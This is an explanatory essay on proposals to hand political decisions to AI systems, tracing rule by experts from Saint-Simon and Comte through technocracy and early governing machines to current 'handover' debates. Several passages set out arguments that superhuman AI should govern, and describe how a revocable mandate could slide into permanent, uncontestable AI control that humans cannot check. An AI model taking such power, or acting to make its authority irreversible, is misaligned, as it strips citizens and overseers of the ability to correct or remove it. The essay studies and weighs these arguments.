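# Delegating political decisions to AI systems: the arguments and the democratic objections

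## What delegating political decisions to AI means

Delegating a political decision to an AI system means giving the system authority to make the decision rather than asking it for advice. Governments already leave many routine decisions to software. Some writers and AI developers think that AI systems that judge better than people should also make large political and scientific decisions, and perhaps even set the general direction of society. The proposal continues a line of thought about rule by experts that goes back to the French thinkers Henri de Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte. Some critics doubt that AI systems would rule well, and some distrust the people who build them. Others hold that citizens should govern themselves even when someone else would do it better.

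### Five levels of delegation

Suppose a country has to set its income tax for next year. An AI system's role could range from playing a minor part in that decision to making it alone.

The smallest role an AI system can have is *advice*. For example, a finance ministry might ask a system to estimate how much several tax schedules would raise and to recommend one. Ministers would then propose a schedule and legislators would vote on it, and both could ignore the recommendation. The system has no authority over the decision, so strictly speaking advice is not yet delegation. In practice, though, officials who accept every recommendation without checking it have delegated the decision, even if they keep the formal power to make it.

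With *rule application*, people write a rule and the AI system works out what follows from it. Part of the American income tax already runs on a fixed rule without AI. On November 5, 2026, the US tax agency, the IRS (2026), announced inflation adjustments to almost 70 tax provisions for the 2027 tax year. Higham (2026), in *IRS unveils 2027 tax changes*, reports that the seven tax brackets stay in place but that people can earn more before they reach a higher one. The standard deduction, an amount that taxpayers subtract from their income before tax, rises for a single person from $16,100 to $16,600, or about 3 percent. The adjustments counter "bracket creep", in which workers whose pay has only kept up with prices have more of their income taxed at higher rates. Congress made the political choice when it wrote the adjustment into law, and calculating the new amounts each year is mostly arithmetic.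 Other tax rules require judgment, such as whether a particular dinner was a business expense, and an AI system that applied them would have to make those judgments itself.

Under a *revocable mandate*, the AI system writes rules itself. A legislature might instruct it to raise a fixed sum in tax each year without adding to the burden on the poorest fifth of households, and let it set the brackets, rates and deductions. The resulting tax schedule would have the force of law. The legislature could rewrite or withdraw the mandate by an ordinary vote, as it can with the mandate of a central bank that sets interest rates within limits set by statute. Even a tight mandate would leave some political choices to the AI system, such as whether to raise the money mostly from young professionals or mostly from retired couples.

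As a *removable government*, the AI system makes all the decisions that governments make, including how much revenue the state needs, what to spend it on and whether to tax income at all. People can still dismiss it, say in a referendum every four years, but they cannot repeal individual taxes they dislike.

A *permanent government* has the same powers, but nobody can dismiss it. Even if it consulted people constantly and set taxes that nearly everyone liked, citizens who disliked the taxes could only ask for a change. They would lack what political philosophers call *non-domination*, which is freedom from a power that they cannot check or contest, even if the holder uses it kindly.

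AI advice draws the least objection, because people still make the decisions. Automated rule application is widespread, and disputes about it tend to concern accuracy, bias and the chance to appeal. Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, observes that automated systems already play a significant role in government decisions and finds it hard to imagine running a complex modern society without them. Serious disagreement about authority begins with the revocable mandate, under which a machine settles questions on which citizens have opposing interests. It is sharpest over the two forms of government by AI. Among supporters, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in a guest post for the research organisation Forethought that handing most high-stakes decisions to AI is very important and much better than keeping human control.

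The levels combine how wide a range of decisions an AI system makes with how easily people can reverse the arrangement, but even a narrow delegation can be hard to undo. *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (Tagiew, 2020) describes smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Some run on a blockchain, a record kept jointly by many computers, so that no single participant can tamper with them. Tagiew thinks laws, including tax law, could work in a similar way, though not necessarily on a blockchain. A tax formula in that form might cover one small matter and still be harder to stop than a government that controls the whole budget but can be removed.

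### Older and newer words for rule by those who know

*Technocracy* is rule by people chosen for technical or scientific expertise. A committee of economists with the power to set the income tax would be a technocratic body. *Epistocracy* is a system that gives more political power to those who know more, for instance by granting an extra vote to citizens who pass a test on public finance. An epistocracy can keep elections and parties, which a technocracy may do without. Advocates of both ideas originally had power among human beings in mind. The case for AI rule also rests on the premise that knowledge should bring authority, but extends it to systems that are not citizens.

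*Algocracy* is a system in which algorithms make or tightly constrain public decisions. The term comes from the sociologist A. Aneesh. Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, lists an earliest use from 1998 and quotes a 2002 paper in which Aneesh used it, though writers usually date it to Aneesh's 2006 book *Virtual Migration*, a study of people in India who worked for American companies over data links without leaving home. Aneesh was writing about management. In the newer kind of firm, software limits what workers can do, so supervisors have less need to watch them than in the older kind. An online tax return that refuses any deduction above a certain figure controls people in the same way, without an official giving an order.

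Algocracy does not require a highly intelligent machine, since a short list of instructions can be enough. It also leaves some people in power. *A. Aneesh, Virtual Migration*, a review of the 2006 book, describes control as flowing to computers and also to "those who program and run them". Tagiew argues that algorithms have no preferences or goals unless engineers introduce them, so an algocracy could serve a dictator or, ideally, a whole people. Tagiew leaves open whether engineers would displace today's economic elites, take orders from them or merge with them.

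An AI system's *designers* are the companies, governments and individuals who train it and set its aims. *Alignment* is how closely the system's aims match the ones people intend it to have. This definition raises a political question, because those people may disagree. According to the essay Keep the Future Human, one problem that aligned AI would have to solve is working out what "we" want, where "we" may be one person, one organisation or humanity broadly. An AI system could set taxes that favour a finance minister's supporters because its aims perfectly match the minister's.

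The most ambitious proposals for delegating political decisions to AI presuppose *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The broadest of these proposals is *handover*, in which humanity entrusts its overall direction to AI. Its supporters are called handoverists. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) found that the idea was common among people who work on AI in San Francisco, but found few concrete accounts of it.

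Definitions of handover vary, and the differences affect the argument. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026), which criticises the idea, defines it as giving control to an all-powerful AI that then has the final say over the future of the species, which amounts to permanent government. The essayist Scott Alexander, who defends handover, defines it more loosely. *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) summarises his view as the belief that people should continue to put their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. That wording does not require a single AI or rule out dismissing it. Alexander also separates handover from *successionism*, the belief that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. This distinction is fair, and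 an argument against successionism is not enough to refute the case for handover.

People can also expect a handover without wanting one, and a forecast that it will happen, right or wrong, is not a reason to approve of it. Dean Ball, an executive at the AI company OpenAI, told a university audience that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" about machines taking over the running of society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball argued that this consensus rests on a feeling that the outcome is inevitable rather than on agreement that it is good. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects rule by AI and does not prefer it, but thinks it better than everyone dying.

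### Three questions

People who argue about AI rule often treat three separate questions as one: whether the AI would decide better, whether it would have the right to decide, and whether people could take the power back.

Whether an AI system would decide better depends on what counts as better. Some parts of a tax decision have a clear test, such as whether revenue matched the system's forecast, but there is no agreed test for choosing between a schedule that favours growth, one that favours equality and one that is easier to understand. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no established science for choosing which goal to optimise for. They also report doubts about whether a society should be optimised at all, because any single goal grossly oversimplifies what people care about. A supporter of delegation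 can reply that legislatures face the same difficulty and choose goals anyway, often badly. This reply has some force as a criticism of legislatures, but an AI system that was excellent at reaching goals would still need to get them from somewhere.

The right to decide is a matter of *legitimacy*, meaning the right to rule, which is distinct from ruling well and from being accepted as ruler. An elected legislature may have the right to pass a wasteful tax, while a foreign power that imposed an excellent one by force would have no right to do so, even if taxpayers came to like it. So showing that an AI system designs better taxes is not enough to establish that it may impose them. That conclusion also requires the premise that whoever decides best is entitled to decide, which is one of the main points the two sides dispute.

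Taking power back from an AI system requires more than the legal right to do so. A legislature might keep the right to cancel the system's mandate yet have no staff left who could run the tax office without it. People would also need to notice that something had gone wrong, which is hard when the system understands the subject far better than they do. Teslo raises a version of this difficulty at the moment of handover, asking how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to receive control. The essay *On visions of a good future for humanity* imagines a slower route, in which the loss of control is at first partial and voluntary, then suddenly becomes permanent and coercive. This is conjecture, and no government has been through it, but it shows why a revocable mandate may become irrevocable over the years without any new decision by the legislature.

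The answers affect one another. The harder a delegation is to reverse, the stronger the evidence people need beforehand that the AI system decides well, because mistakes will be harder to correct. If they cannot reverse it at all, a bad choice also binds future generations, who had no say in it.

### Judging by results and judging by procedure

An *instrumental argument* about a form of government is based only on the results that government produces. A *procedural argument* is based on the claim that the way a decision is made matters in itself. Suppose that an AI system and an elected legislature independently arrive at the same tax schedule. On an instrumental view, it makes no difference which of them enacts it, apart from the time and money the process takes and its effects on later decisions. On a procedural view, it may make a great difference, because citizens take part in making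 the rule that binds them, through representatives they chose, only if the legislature enacts it.

In November 2026, executives of rival AI companies used both kinds of reasoning in a public argument about handing power to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that supporters of delegation compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. This instrumental argument is a good one for cars, because nearly everyone wants to arrive unhurt, but people have no such shared goal for a tax. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a procedural argument in a statement quoted by Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that a society should not give up its legitimacy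 or its self-determination to become more efficient or more secure.

Both instrumental and procedural arguments can be made for or against delegation. Many defences of democracy are instrumental, such as the claim that elections let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and evidence that an AI system governed better could weaken them. A good deal of delegation might be acceptable on procedural grounds if citizens had voted for it and could vote to end it. Evidence of better results does not refute the view that people are entitled to make their own laws, but someone who holds that view may still decide that a large enough gain outweighs the loss of self-government.

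### What different kinds of evidence can answer

No single kind of evidence covers all three questions. History shows what happened when experts or machines gained power, including whether they gave it up, but the cases are few and the machines were far weaker than those of 2026. Philosophy addresses the right to decide, which no measurement can settle, and can expose a missing premise in an argument from results. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how accurate each voter must be for a majority to outdo a single expert, but not whether real voters meet those assumptions. Experiments and tests of AI systems bear most directly on the quality of decisions, provided that researchers can say what a good decision would be, but they usually involve tasks much smaller than a national budget. Government practice involves real citizens and real errors, and it gives the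 best evidence on whether officials catch mistakes, hear appeals and switch off a failing system. Most of this evidence comes from applying rules, so it supports only cautious conclusions about government by AI. Surveys measure whether people would accept an AI system as a decision-maker. Acceptance affects whether such an arrangement could last, but it does not establish whether the system has a right to rule or would govern well.

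## Rule by experts from Saint-Simon to the first governing machines

### Saint-Simon's councils and chambers

Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825) was a French aristocrat who fought in the American War of Independence, speculated in property during the French Revolution and spent much of his later life in poverty. He wrote many plans for societies in which knowledge would bring authority. The earliest, in his *Letters of an Inhabitant of Geneva to His Contemporaries* (1803, translated 2024), begins with a public subscription at Isaac Newton's tomb. Anyone may give any sum, and each donor names three mathematicians, three physicists, three chemists, three physiologists, three writers, three painters and three musicians. The three people with the most votes in each field share the money. Donors vote again every year and may re-elect the same people indefinitely.

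The twenty-one winners would not govern. They could not accept posts, honours or money from any particular group, and Saint-Simon assured property owners that this rule would protect everyone from the drawbacks of giving such people power. He explained that new ideas usually come mixed with bad ones, and that an inventor with power would often insist on carrying out both. The founder of the tradition thus gave a good argument against rule by experts. He wanted scholars to hold spiritual power, or authority over belief and education, and property owners to hold temporal power, the ordinary power to command. Everyone would help choose the leaders.

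Saint-Simon goes much further later in the letters, where he reports hearing God announce in the night that the twenty-one would form a Council of Newton and represent him on earth. The council would divide humanity into English, French, German and Italian sections, each with its own council. The mathematician with the most votes would preside over each council. Women could subscribe and hold office. Elections would continue, but the chief council could reject anyone it judged to lack the most advanced knowledge in the field. Everyone would have to work, under the chief council's direction. European armies would impose the new religion on Asia and Africa, whose peoples the voice calls the children of Cain. The councils were still supposed to leave temporal power alone, but the chief council would have held a good deal of it by directing all labour and overruling voters.

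Saint-Simon argued that scientists should be trusted because they can predict things. Astronomers foretell eclipses and chemists know which stones will make lime, and both earn their reputations because other people can check the results. He conceded that scientists could predict only a few things accurately. He also saw that ordinary donors would not know whom to vote for, and suggested asking mathematicians to name the best mathematicians.

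Saint-Simon told the poor in *Letters from an Inhabitant of Geneva to His Contemporaries* that property owners ruled them because owners knew more, and that "power should be distributed according to the degree of enlightenment" (1976 Oxford translation). His evidence was that the common people had caused a famine when they held power during the Revolution. That is a single episode, and war, bad harvests and a collapsing currency also contributed to the hunger.

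By 1819 Saint-Simon had lost patience with governments altogether. In a short text known as the Parable, he asked readers to imagine that France suddenly lost its 3,000 best scientists, artists and artisans, among whom he counted bankers, farmers and masons. He thought the country would need at least a generation to recover. He then asked them to imagine that it lost 30,000 other people instead, including the king's brother, the ministers, the judges, the bishops and the 10,000 richest idle landowners. The French would be sad, he wrote, because they were kind, but plenty of people could fill the vacancies and the state would suffer no harm. The authorities prosecuted him, but a jury acquitted him.

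Saint-Simon published the Parable in *L'Organisateur*, his periodical of 1819 and 1820, where he also proposed a parliament of three chambers. A Chamber of Invention, made up of 200 civil engineers and 100 poets, painters, sculptors, architects and musicians, would plan public works and festivals. A Chamber of Examination, made up of 300 mathematicians and natural scientists, would check these projects and supervise education. A Chamber of Execution, made up of leading industrialists, would set taxes and carry the projects out. Saint-Simon wanted one of the first projects to be a chain of public gardens with resident musicians, covering about 20,000 hectares along the roads and canals.

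He thought that a country run in this way would hardly need a government. In an extract from *L'Organisateur* in Anarchy is Order's *Henri de Saint-Simon Reader*, he observes that people usually tell their rulers to make society happy without deciding how, which leaves the rulers free to do as they please. He proposed that society decide in advance that its aim was to apply the knowledge gained in the sciences, fine arts and crafts to people's needs. Every remaining question would then have a correct answer, reached by "scientific demonstrations, absolutely independent of all human will". Commanding people would almost disappear, and keeping order would become a minor police function that citizens could largely share.

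The weak point is the aim of meeting people's needs. A canal and a hospital would both meet that aim, and when there is money for only one, experts cannot demonstrate which to build.

### Who wrote about "the administration of things"

Saint-Simon did not write the best-known summary of his politics, that the government of persons will give way to the administration of things. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called it "Saint-Simon's famous phrase" in his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. In *The Administration of Things*, Ben Kafka, a historian of media, traced it to an 1822 essay by Auguste Comte, then Saint-Simon's secretary: "The government of things replaces that of men." Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, produced the familiar wording in 1878 and connected it with Saint-Simon without mentioning Comte. Saint-Simon had commissioned Comte's essay and wanted the credit for it, which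 probably added to later readers' confusion.

The idea does belong to Saint-Simon, though an essay in the Anarchy is Order collection reports that nobody has found Engels's phrase in Saint-Simon's works. The essay quotes Saint-Simon as writing that an enlightened society needs only to be administered. The contrast between governing people and administering things is older. Kafka found it in a 1789 report on the government of Paris, whose author expected the city to do both.

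Comte and Engels both wrote of replacing the government of people with that of things, but they meant it differently. Comte had in mind Montesquieu's remark that many things govern men, such as climate, religion and customs. He wanted laws discovered by experts to replace the arbitrary will of rulers. Engels meant the things people would manage once the state had withered away, and his followers wrote of locomotives and machinery. He saw no special role for experts, since workers would know how to run production themselves. This complicates any history that traces rule by experts directly from Saint-Simon through Marxism.

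An objection by the French sociologist Raymond Aron applies to both versions. He argued that anyone who wants to administer all objects must also control all individuals. A railway timetable, for example, also determines when train drivers have to get up, and a bread ration determines who eats.

### Comte's science of politics

Comte (1798–1857) gave the programme a theory of history. According to his law of three stages, every branch of knowledge develops in the same order. In the theological stage, people explain events by the will of gods. In the metaphysical stage, they explain them by abstractions such as "nature" or "essence". In the positive stage, they stop looking for ultimate causes and use observation to find laws that connect events. Simple subjects reach the positive stage before complicated ones, so astronomy came first, followed by physics, chemistry and physiology. Saint-Simon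 had made part of this argument in 1803, when he wrote that astronomers had driven out the astrologers and that physiologists should now do the same to the philosophers.

Comte expected the study of society to be the last to become a science. In his 1822 *Plan of the Scientific Work Necessary to Reorganise Society*, he classed the divine right of kings as theological politics and the sovereignty of the people as metaphysical politics, and argued that a science would replace both. There is no freedom of conscience in astronomy, he wrote, because everyone would think it absurd to reject principles that competent people had established. He thought politics was different only because the old principles had collapsed and the new ones did not exist yet.

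Comte expected political disagreement to fade without the police silencing anyone, just as hardly anyone denies that the earth goes round the sun, though no law obliges people to believe it. In one respect he was harsher on popular self-government than on monarchy. In a passage that Kafka quotes, he warned that if society as a whole could take the legislator's place, power would be as arbitrary as before and do even more harm. A scientific politics, by contrast, "prescribes as unequivocally as possible the political action" suited to each era.

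The argument for rule by experts that readers have drawn from Saint-Simon and Comte runs roughly as follows:

1. Society follows laws that observation can discover.
2. Only people with scientific training can discover these laws and work out what follows from them.
3. Where competent people have established a result, everyone else should accept it.
4. Therefore scientists should decide what society does.

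The first two premises amount to the claim that politics can be a science. The third is about what people should believe. The conclusion is about who should have power, and it does not follow without two further premises: that society has an agreed aim, and that the people who know best how to reach it are entitled to give orders.

Comte believed that nobody has to choose an aim for society, because civilisation develops along a fixed course that politics can smooth or obstruct but cannot change. Even if such a course existed, its existence would not make it desirable.

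Comte was more cautious about who should have the right to give orders than his reputation suggests. In the *System of Positive Polity* (1851–1854), he kept scientists out of government. Heads of industry would hold temporal power, with three bankers at the top of each small republic, and office-holders would name their own successors. Priests of a new Religion of Humanity would hold spiritual power. They would be trained in all the sciences and would teach, advise and settle quarrels, but have no wealth or political office. Comte intended this separation as a safeguard, but it is a fairly weak one, since the priests would educate every banker and there would be no elected body to appeal to.

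### Replies from Mill, Bakunin and Hayek

John Stuart Mill almost became a convert. He read Comte's early essay at 22, and Kafka quotes an 1841 letter in which Mill thanked Comte for the "strong jolt" that helped separate him from Jeremy Bentham's school. But soon after reading the essay, in October 1829, Mill complained to Gustave d'Eichthal, a follower of Saint-Simon, that Comte wrote as if society existed for a single purpose. Mill argued that people do not live for one end, and that achieving any one end completely would not make them happy.

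In his fuller assessment, *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865), Mill accepted much of Comte's law of three stages and agreed that people who have not studied a subject should respect the settled opinion of those who have. But he objected to organising those experts into an authority. In *On Liberty* (1859) he had already accused Comte of planning a despotism of society over the individual stricter than anything in ancient philosophy. His objection also bears on how far anyone should trust experts. Agreement among astronomers is good evidence because each of them was free to disagree and would have gained by proving the others wrong. If a priesthood could decide who counted as an astronomer, their agreement would be much weaker evidence. Mill did accept some unequal political power, and in 1861 he proposed extra votes for the educated, a form of epistocracy.

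In *God and the State*, written in 1871, the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin imagined an academy of the most distinguished scientists, moved only by love of truth, that made laws in perfect agreement with the latest discoveries. He thought even this arrangement would be monstrous, for three reasons. First, science is always incomplete, so laws based on it would force people to live in ways that did not suit them. Second, people who obeyed laws out of reverence for a science they did not understand would be living like animals. Third, sovereign power would corrupt the scientists. They would soon care less about science than about keeping their position, which they could do most surely by making everyone else more ignorant and more dependent on them.

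Bakunin accepted advice from experts but would not delegate decisions to them. He would consult a bootmaker about boots and an engineer about railways, as long as he could compare several opinions and decide for himself. His argument about corruption is plausible but proves less than he wanted, because it applies to any body with power. He acknowledged this when he extended it to elected parliaments, though he noted that voters can at least replace their members. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to permanent power than to expert power.

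Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, attacked the idea that society is something an engineer can run. In *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, published as a series of articles in 1941 and as a book in 1952, he criticised *scientism*, by which he meant copying the methods of the natural sciences in fields where they do not fit. In the chapter *Engineers and Planners*, he called the popularity of economic planning "directly traceable" to such ideas. An engineer building a bridge has one aim and knows and controls the materials, but nobody has that kind of knowledge or control over an economy. The relevant facts are scattered among millions of people, and many are small and short-lived, such as which supplier will be late this week. This point was also central to Hayek's side of the economic calculation debate, which was about whether planners could manage without market prices.

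Hayek traced the error to the École Polytechnique, the engineering school in Paris. He had some grounds for this, since Prosper Enfantin, who led Saint-Simon's followers after his death, wanted the school to spread their ideas through society, and several of its graduates joined the movement. But the Saint-Simonians never governed France. They promoted railways and banks and founded a society to study a canal at Suez, working through investors and the existing state. Their advice was influential, and much of it was useful. Hayek's claim about scattered knowledge is stronger than his historical account and does not depend on it.

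### Engineers in place of owners

In the United States, advocates of rule by experts turned from scientists to engineers. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) that modern industry had become one connected machine that only technicians understood. He said its owners made money by running it below capacity, because scarce goods fetch higher prices, and he called this sabotage. He argued that a small number of engineers could stop the whole economy within weeks by refusing to work, and he sketched a "soviet of technicians" that would take over the allocation of resources from the owners. He did not expect this soon, because he thought engineers were too comfortable to revolt.

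The word "technocracy" was new at the time. Jańczuk (2026) notes in *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that writers often credit it to William Henry Smyth, who used it for the coordination of science, technology and skill in managing national industry. Howard Scott, who had led a small New York research group called the Technical Alliance just after the First World War, turned it into a movement. His ideas suddenly found an audience in 1932, when factories stood idle and millions were out of work, and he founded Technocracy Inc. the following year.

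The group wanted experts to take over the economy and abolish money. According to Jańczuk, citizens would receive energy certificates and spend them on goods priced by the energy used to make them, regardless of supply and demand. The certificates would expire so that nobody could grow rich by saving them. The proposal had the appeal of replacing a human convention with a physical quantity, but energy use is a poor guide to scarcity. An hour with a surgeon uses very little energy, so its price would stay low even if there were too few surgeons.

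Technocracy Inc. never governed even a town. Jańczuk attributes its failure to its hierarchy, special salute, military manner and alleged anti-Catholicism, which reminded people of fascism. It also failed because reporters discovered that Scott had exaggerated his engineering credentials, and because the New Deal offered relief without abolishing Congress. The historian William Akin, in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977), stressed that the technocrats had no workable account of how they would come to power. Their failure shows how hard it is to persuade citizens to hand over power, but it provides almost no evidence of how well engineers would have used it.

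### The first governing machines

The idea that a machine might replace the experts appeared soon after the first electronic computers. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, on control and communication in animals and machines. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed it in *Le Monde* on December 28 of that year and asked whether it could lead to a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing.

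Dubarle imagined a machine that gathered data about production, markets and average human psychology and calculated how events would probably unfold. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every political contest and could coordinate everybody else's decisions. He recognised that people change their behaviour in response to attempts to predict it, which made the machine technically difficult, but he was more worried that it would work. It might produce a population that was content on average, in a world that anyone who saw it clearly would find worse than hell.

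Wiener answered in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the danger lay in the people who used the machine, which was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. A small group could use such machines to increase its power over everyone else. Leaders might also govern, even without a computer, by methods so narrow and indifferent to human possibilities that a machine might as well have devised them.

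Wiener's warning about users applies however capable the machine becomes, but his reassurance about the machine itself held only while machines stayed as crude as they were in 1950. He knew this, and in the same book he warned people against letting a machine that could learn decide their conduct unless they had first examined how it worked. Ten years later, in an article on the consequences of automation, he wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted.

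The Soviet Union made the most ambitious attempt to run an economy with computers. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, proposed using army computers for civilian planning as well. The army rejected the proposal, and Kitov lost his post and his party membership. In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in a plan later known as OGAS, the Russian initials for a national automated system for managing the economy. It called for one computing centre in Moscow, about 200 in other major cities and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Planners would use production data sent up the network to calculate and adjust the national plan. Glushkov also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments, but a senior colleague persuaded him to drop this.

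The Soviet Union never built the national network. On October 1, 1970, the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, discussed the project while its two most powerful members, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, were away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, and the committee approved a much smaller programme. Over the following years, ministries and factories installed many computer systems of their own, most of which could not exchange data. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters blames rivalry among Soviet institutions. The Finance Ministry and the Central Statistical Administration each stood to lose influence if the other controlled the network, and factory managers who padded their figures did not want Moscow to see the real ones.

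The failure of OGAS counts against the hope that a technical system will end politics, because the officials who had to approve the system and the people who would have supplied its data had interests of their own. It does not settle whether a computer could have planned the Soviet economy, since this was never tried.

Chile got further with less equipment. Salvador Allende's socialist government, elected in 1970, had nationalised many companies and was struggling to manage them. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official at the state development agency, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help. The system they designed, Cybersyn, had four parts. A network of telex machines (typewriters that sent text over telephone lines) linked factories to Santiago. A statistical program compared each factory's daily figures with their expected range and flagged unusual changes. An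 economic simulator was supposed to let officials test policies in advance. An operations room had seven swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests, which officials could press to call up charts on the walls.

Beer wanted to avoid centralised command. When the program flagged a problem, the warning would go to the factory first, and higher levels would hear of it only if the factory failed to solve it within a set time. Beer liked to tell how he had explained the structure to Allende level by level. As he was about to say that the top level was the president, Allende exclaimed that it was, at last, the people. The intention was sincere, but the same telex lines could have carried orders downwards as easily, and only the habits of the people in charge would have prevented it.

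Eden Medina tells the history of Project Cybersyn in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). By May 1973 a little over a quarter of the nationalised companies had joined the system to some extent. Their data often arrived late, the simulator never guided policy, and the operations room remained a prototype with hand-drawn charts. The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to bring down the government. Officials used it to find out which roads were open and where goods were scarce, and to direct the trucks still running. At the height of the strike it carried about 2,000 messages a day. The most important part of Cybersyn therefore helped people communicate quickly and made no decisions. The project ended with the military coup of September 11, 1973, and soldiers destroyed the operations room.

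### How far the precedents reach

Planners and ministers were to keep the decisions under both OGAS and Cybersyn, so both systems belong with advice among the levels of delegation. The more successful examples of expert authority, such as independent central banks, involve human officials with a narrow task. No case in this history shows what happens when a machine holds broad political authority, or whether people could take it back. Neither the collapse of Technocracy Inc. nor the usefulness of Chile's telex machines is therefore evidence of how well AI would govern.

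The arguments apply to AI better than the historical cases do, though not all equally well. Bakunin's point that science is incomplete weakens as the decision-maker comes to know more, but his objection to obeying laws one does not understand grows stronger, because the gap between an AI and a citizen could be far wider than the gap between a professor and a peasant. His prediction that rulers will come to serve themselves was a generalisation about human beings, who have ambitions and careers. An AI system might lack these, or its training might give it something similar, and nineteenth-century history is not evidence either way. Hayek's problem would shrink if AI systems could collect scattered facts faster than any ministry, but intelligence alone would not give them knowledge that a shopkeeper has shared with no one. Mill's objection to a single end is unaffected, because it did not assume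 that the planners lacked intelligence.

The largest difference between these experts and an AI system is how far outsiders could check their judgement. Saint-Simon's scientists, Comte's priests and Veblen's engineers claimed to know more than the public, but not to exceed all human judgement. If a mathematician on the Council of Newton made a mistake, a mathematician outside it could point it out. Saint-Simon relied on this when he advised voters to ask the experts about each other. If an AI system judged better than every human being, outsiders could still test its predictions against the results, as they do with predictions of eclipses. But for decisions whose results take decades to appear, or whose merits depend on what people value, they would have to rely on the system's own account or on the opinion of another AI.

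## The philosophical case for letting AI decide

Comte never explained why knowledge should give anyone the right to command, but more recent writers have tried to. Some appeal to better results or to a theory of what authority is for. Others point to the power that unelected officials already hold, or warn that countries that keep people in charge will lose to those that do not.

### Better results

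The American philosopher Jason Brennan made the best-known recent case for epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016). In outline, his argument runs:

1. Governments force their decisions on everyone, and bad decisions can cost people their money, their freedom or their lives.
2. People have a right not to have such decisions forced on them by a body that is incompetent or acts in bad faith.
3. Electorates are often incompetent.
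4. So if some form of epistocracy would decide more competently, it should replace democracy.

Brennan supports the right to competent decisions by comparing voters to a jury. If jurors in a murder trial ignored the evidence, or convicted the defendant because they disliked his religion, nearly everyone would agree that the state should not enforce the verdict. Brennan sees no reason to hold an electorate to a lower standard. Plenty of evidence shows that voters know little. In July 2010 the Pew Research Center found that only 34 percent of Americans knew that the bank bailout of 2008 had become law under George W. Bush rather than Barack Obama. Brennan attributes this ignorance to weak incentives rather than stupidity, since one vote almost never changes the result of an election and few people therefore have a reason to study public finance.

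Ignorant voters do not always produce incompetent government, however. They elect representatives rather than setting tax rates themselves, and parties, civil servants and courts all affect what becomes law. The Condorcet jury theorem gives exact conditions under which a large group of poorly informed voters can make better decisions than an expert. Brennan grants that institutions reduce the effects of ignorance. Epistocracy should therefore be compared with what democratic governments actually do, which is often much better than their voters' test scores would suggest.

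He also accepts the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing better does not by itself entitle anyone to rule, and claims only that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling. That claim would justify taking power from a bad electorate, but not giving it to anyone in particular. An AI system would have to meet the same demanding standard. A defendant convicted on a whim has a complaint even if the jurors decide most cases well. Taxpayers would have a similar complaint about an AI system that set most taxes expertly but occasionally did something absurd, unless someone could catch the absurd decisions in time.

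One of Brennan's proposals comes close to rule by algorithm. Under what he calls government by simulated oracle, all citizens would vote, supply details such as their age and income, and take a short test of political knowledge. Statisticians would then estimate how the same people would have voted if everyone had scored full marks, and that estimate would decide the result. Everyone would keep the right to vote, but no one could check the estimate, because the fully informed electorate does not exist, and two reasonable statistical models might produce different winners.

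Henrik Skaug Sætra, a Norwegian political scientist, applied the argument from results to machines in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He observed that AI already outdid people at some tasks that require strategy and the analysis of large amounts of data, and that few activities fit this description better than politics. He then assumed an AI system that could form policy better than people, and asked whether political theory still offered a good reason not to let it govern. He considered five objections:

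- People are political by nature, and live less fully if they take no part in governing.
- A government is legitimate only if citizens participate in it.
- Machines are not moral beings.
- Citizens cannot see how a machine reaches its decisions.
- Nobody answers for those decisions when they turn out badly.

Sætra concluded that these objections do not defeat AI technocracy, as long as people control the direction and basic goals of society and there are mechanisms for control and backup. He thought such a system might give citizens better ways to participate. In effect, he was defending a very broad mandate that people could revoke.

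His division of labour answers some of the objections well. People who argue about whether growth or equality should come first are still taking part in politics, and a machine that is not a moral being can serve moral aims that people give it. But goals and policies are hard to separate. Citizens often discover how much they care about equality only when they see what a particular tax would cost them. Even a clear goal leaves political choices open, as the tax mandate did, so whoever makes those choices does much of the governing.

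Requiring human control raises a further problem. Sætra assumes that people judge policy less well than the machine, so they will often be wrong when they overrule it. If they never overrule it for this reason, their control is a formality. They could still usefully keep a right to intervene in emergencies, but they would need some way to recognise an emergency.

Bentham's Bulldog applies the argument from results to moral questions. He wants to hand decisions to AI systems that reflect philosophically, because he thinks they are more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to cause a moral catastrophe. Large majorities have accepted slavery and other practices that almost everyone now condemns, which gives his view some support. But such a system would be hard to test beforehand. When it disagreed with its examiners on a moral question, they could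 not easily tell whether it had found an insight or made a mistake. They would also learn little from its agreement about whether it could improve on their views. They could ask for its reasons and see whether they found them persuasive, but the system would only need to give advice for that. Delegation would add something only when people heard the reasons and still refused to act on them.

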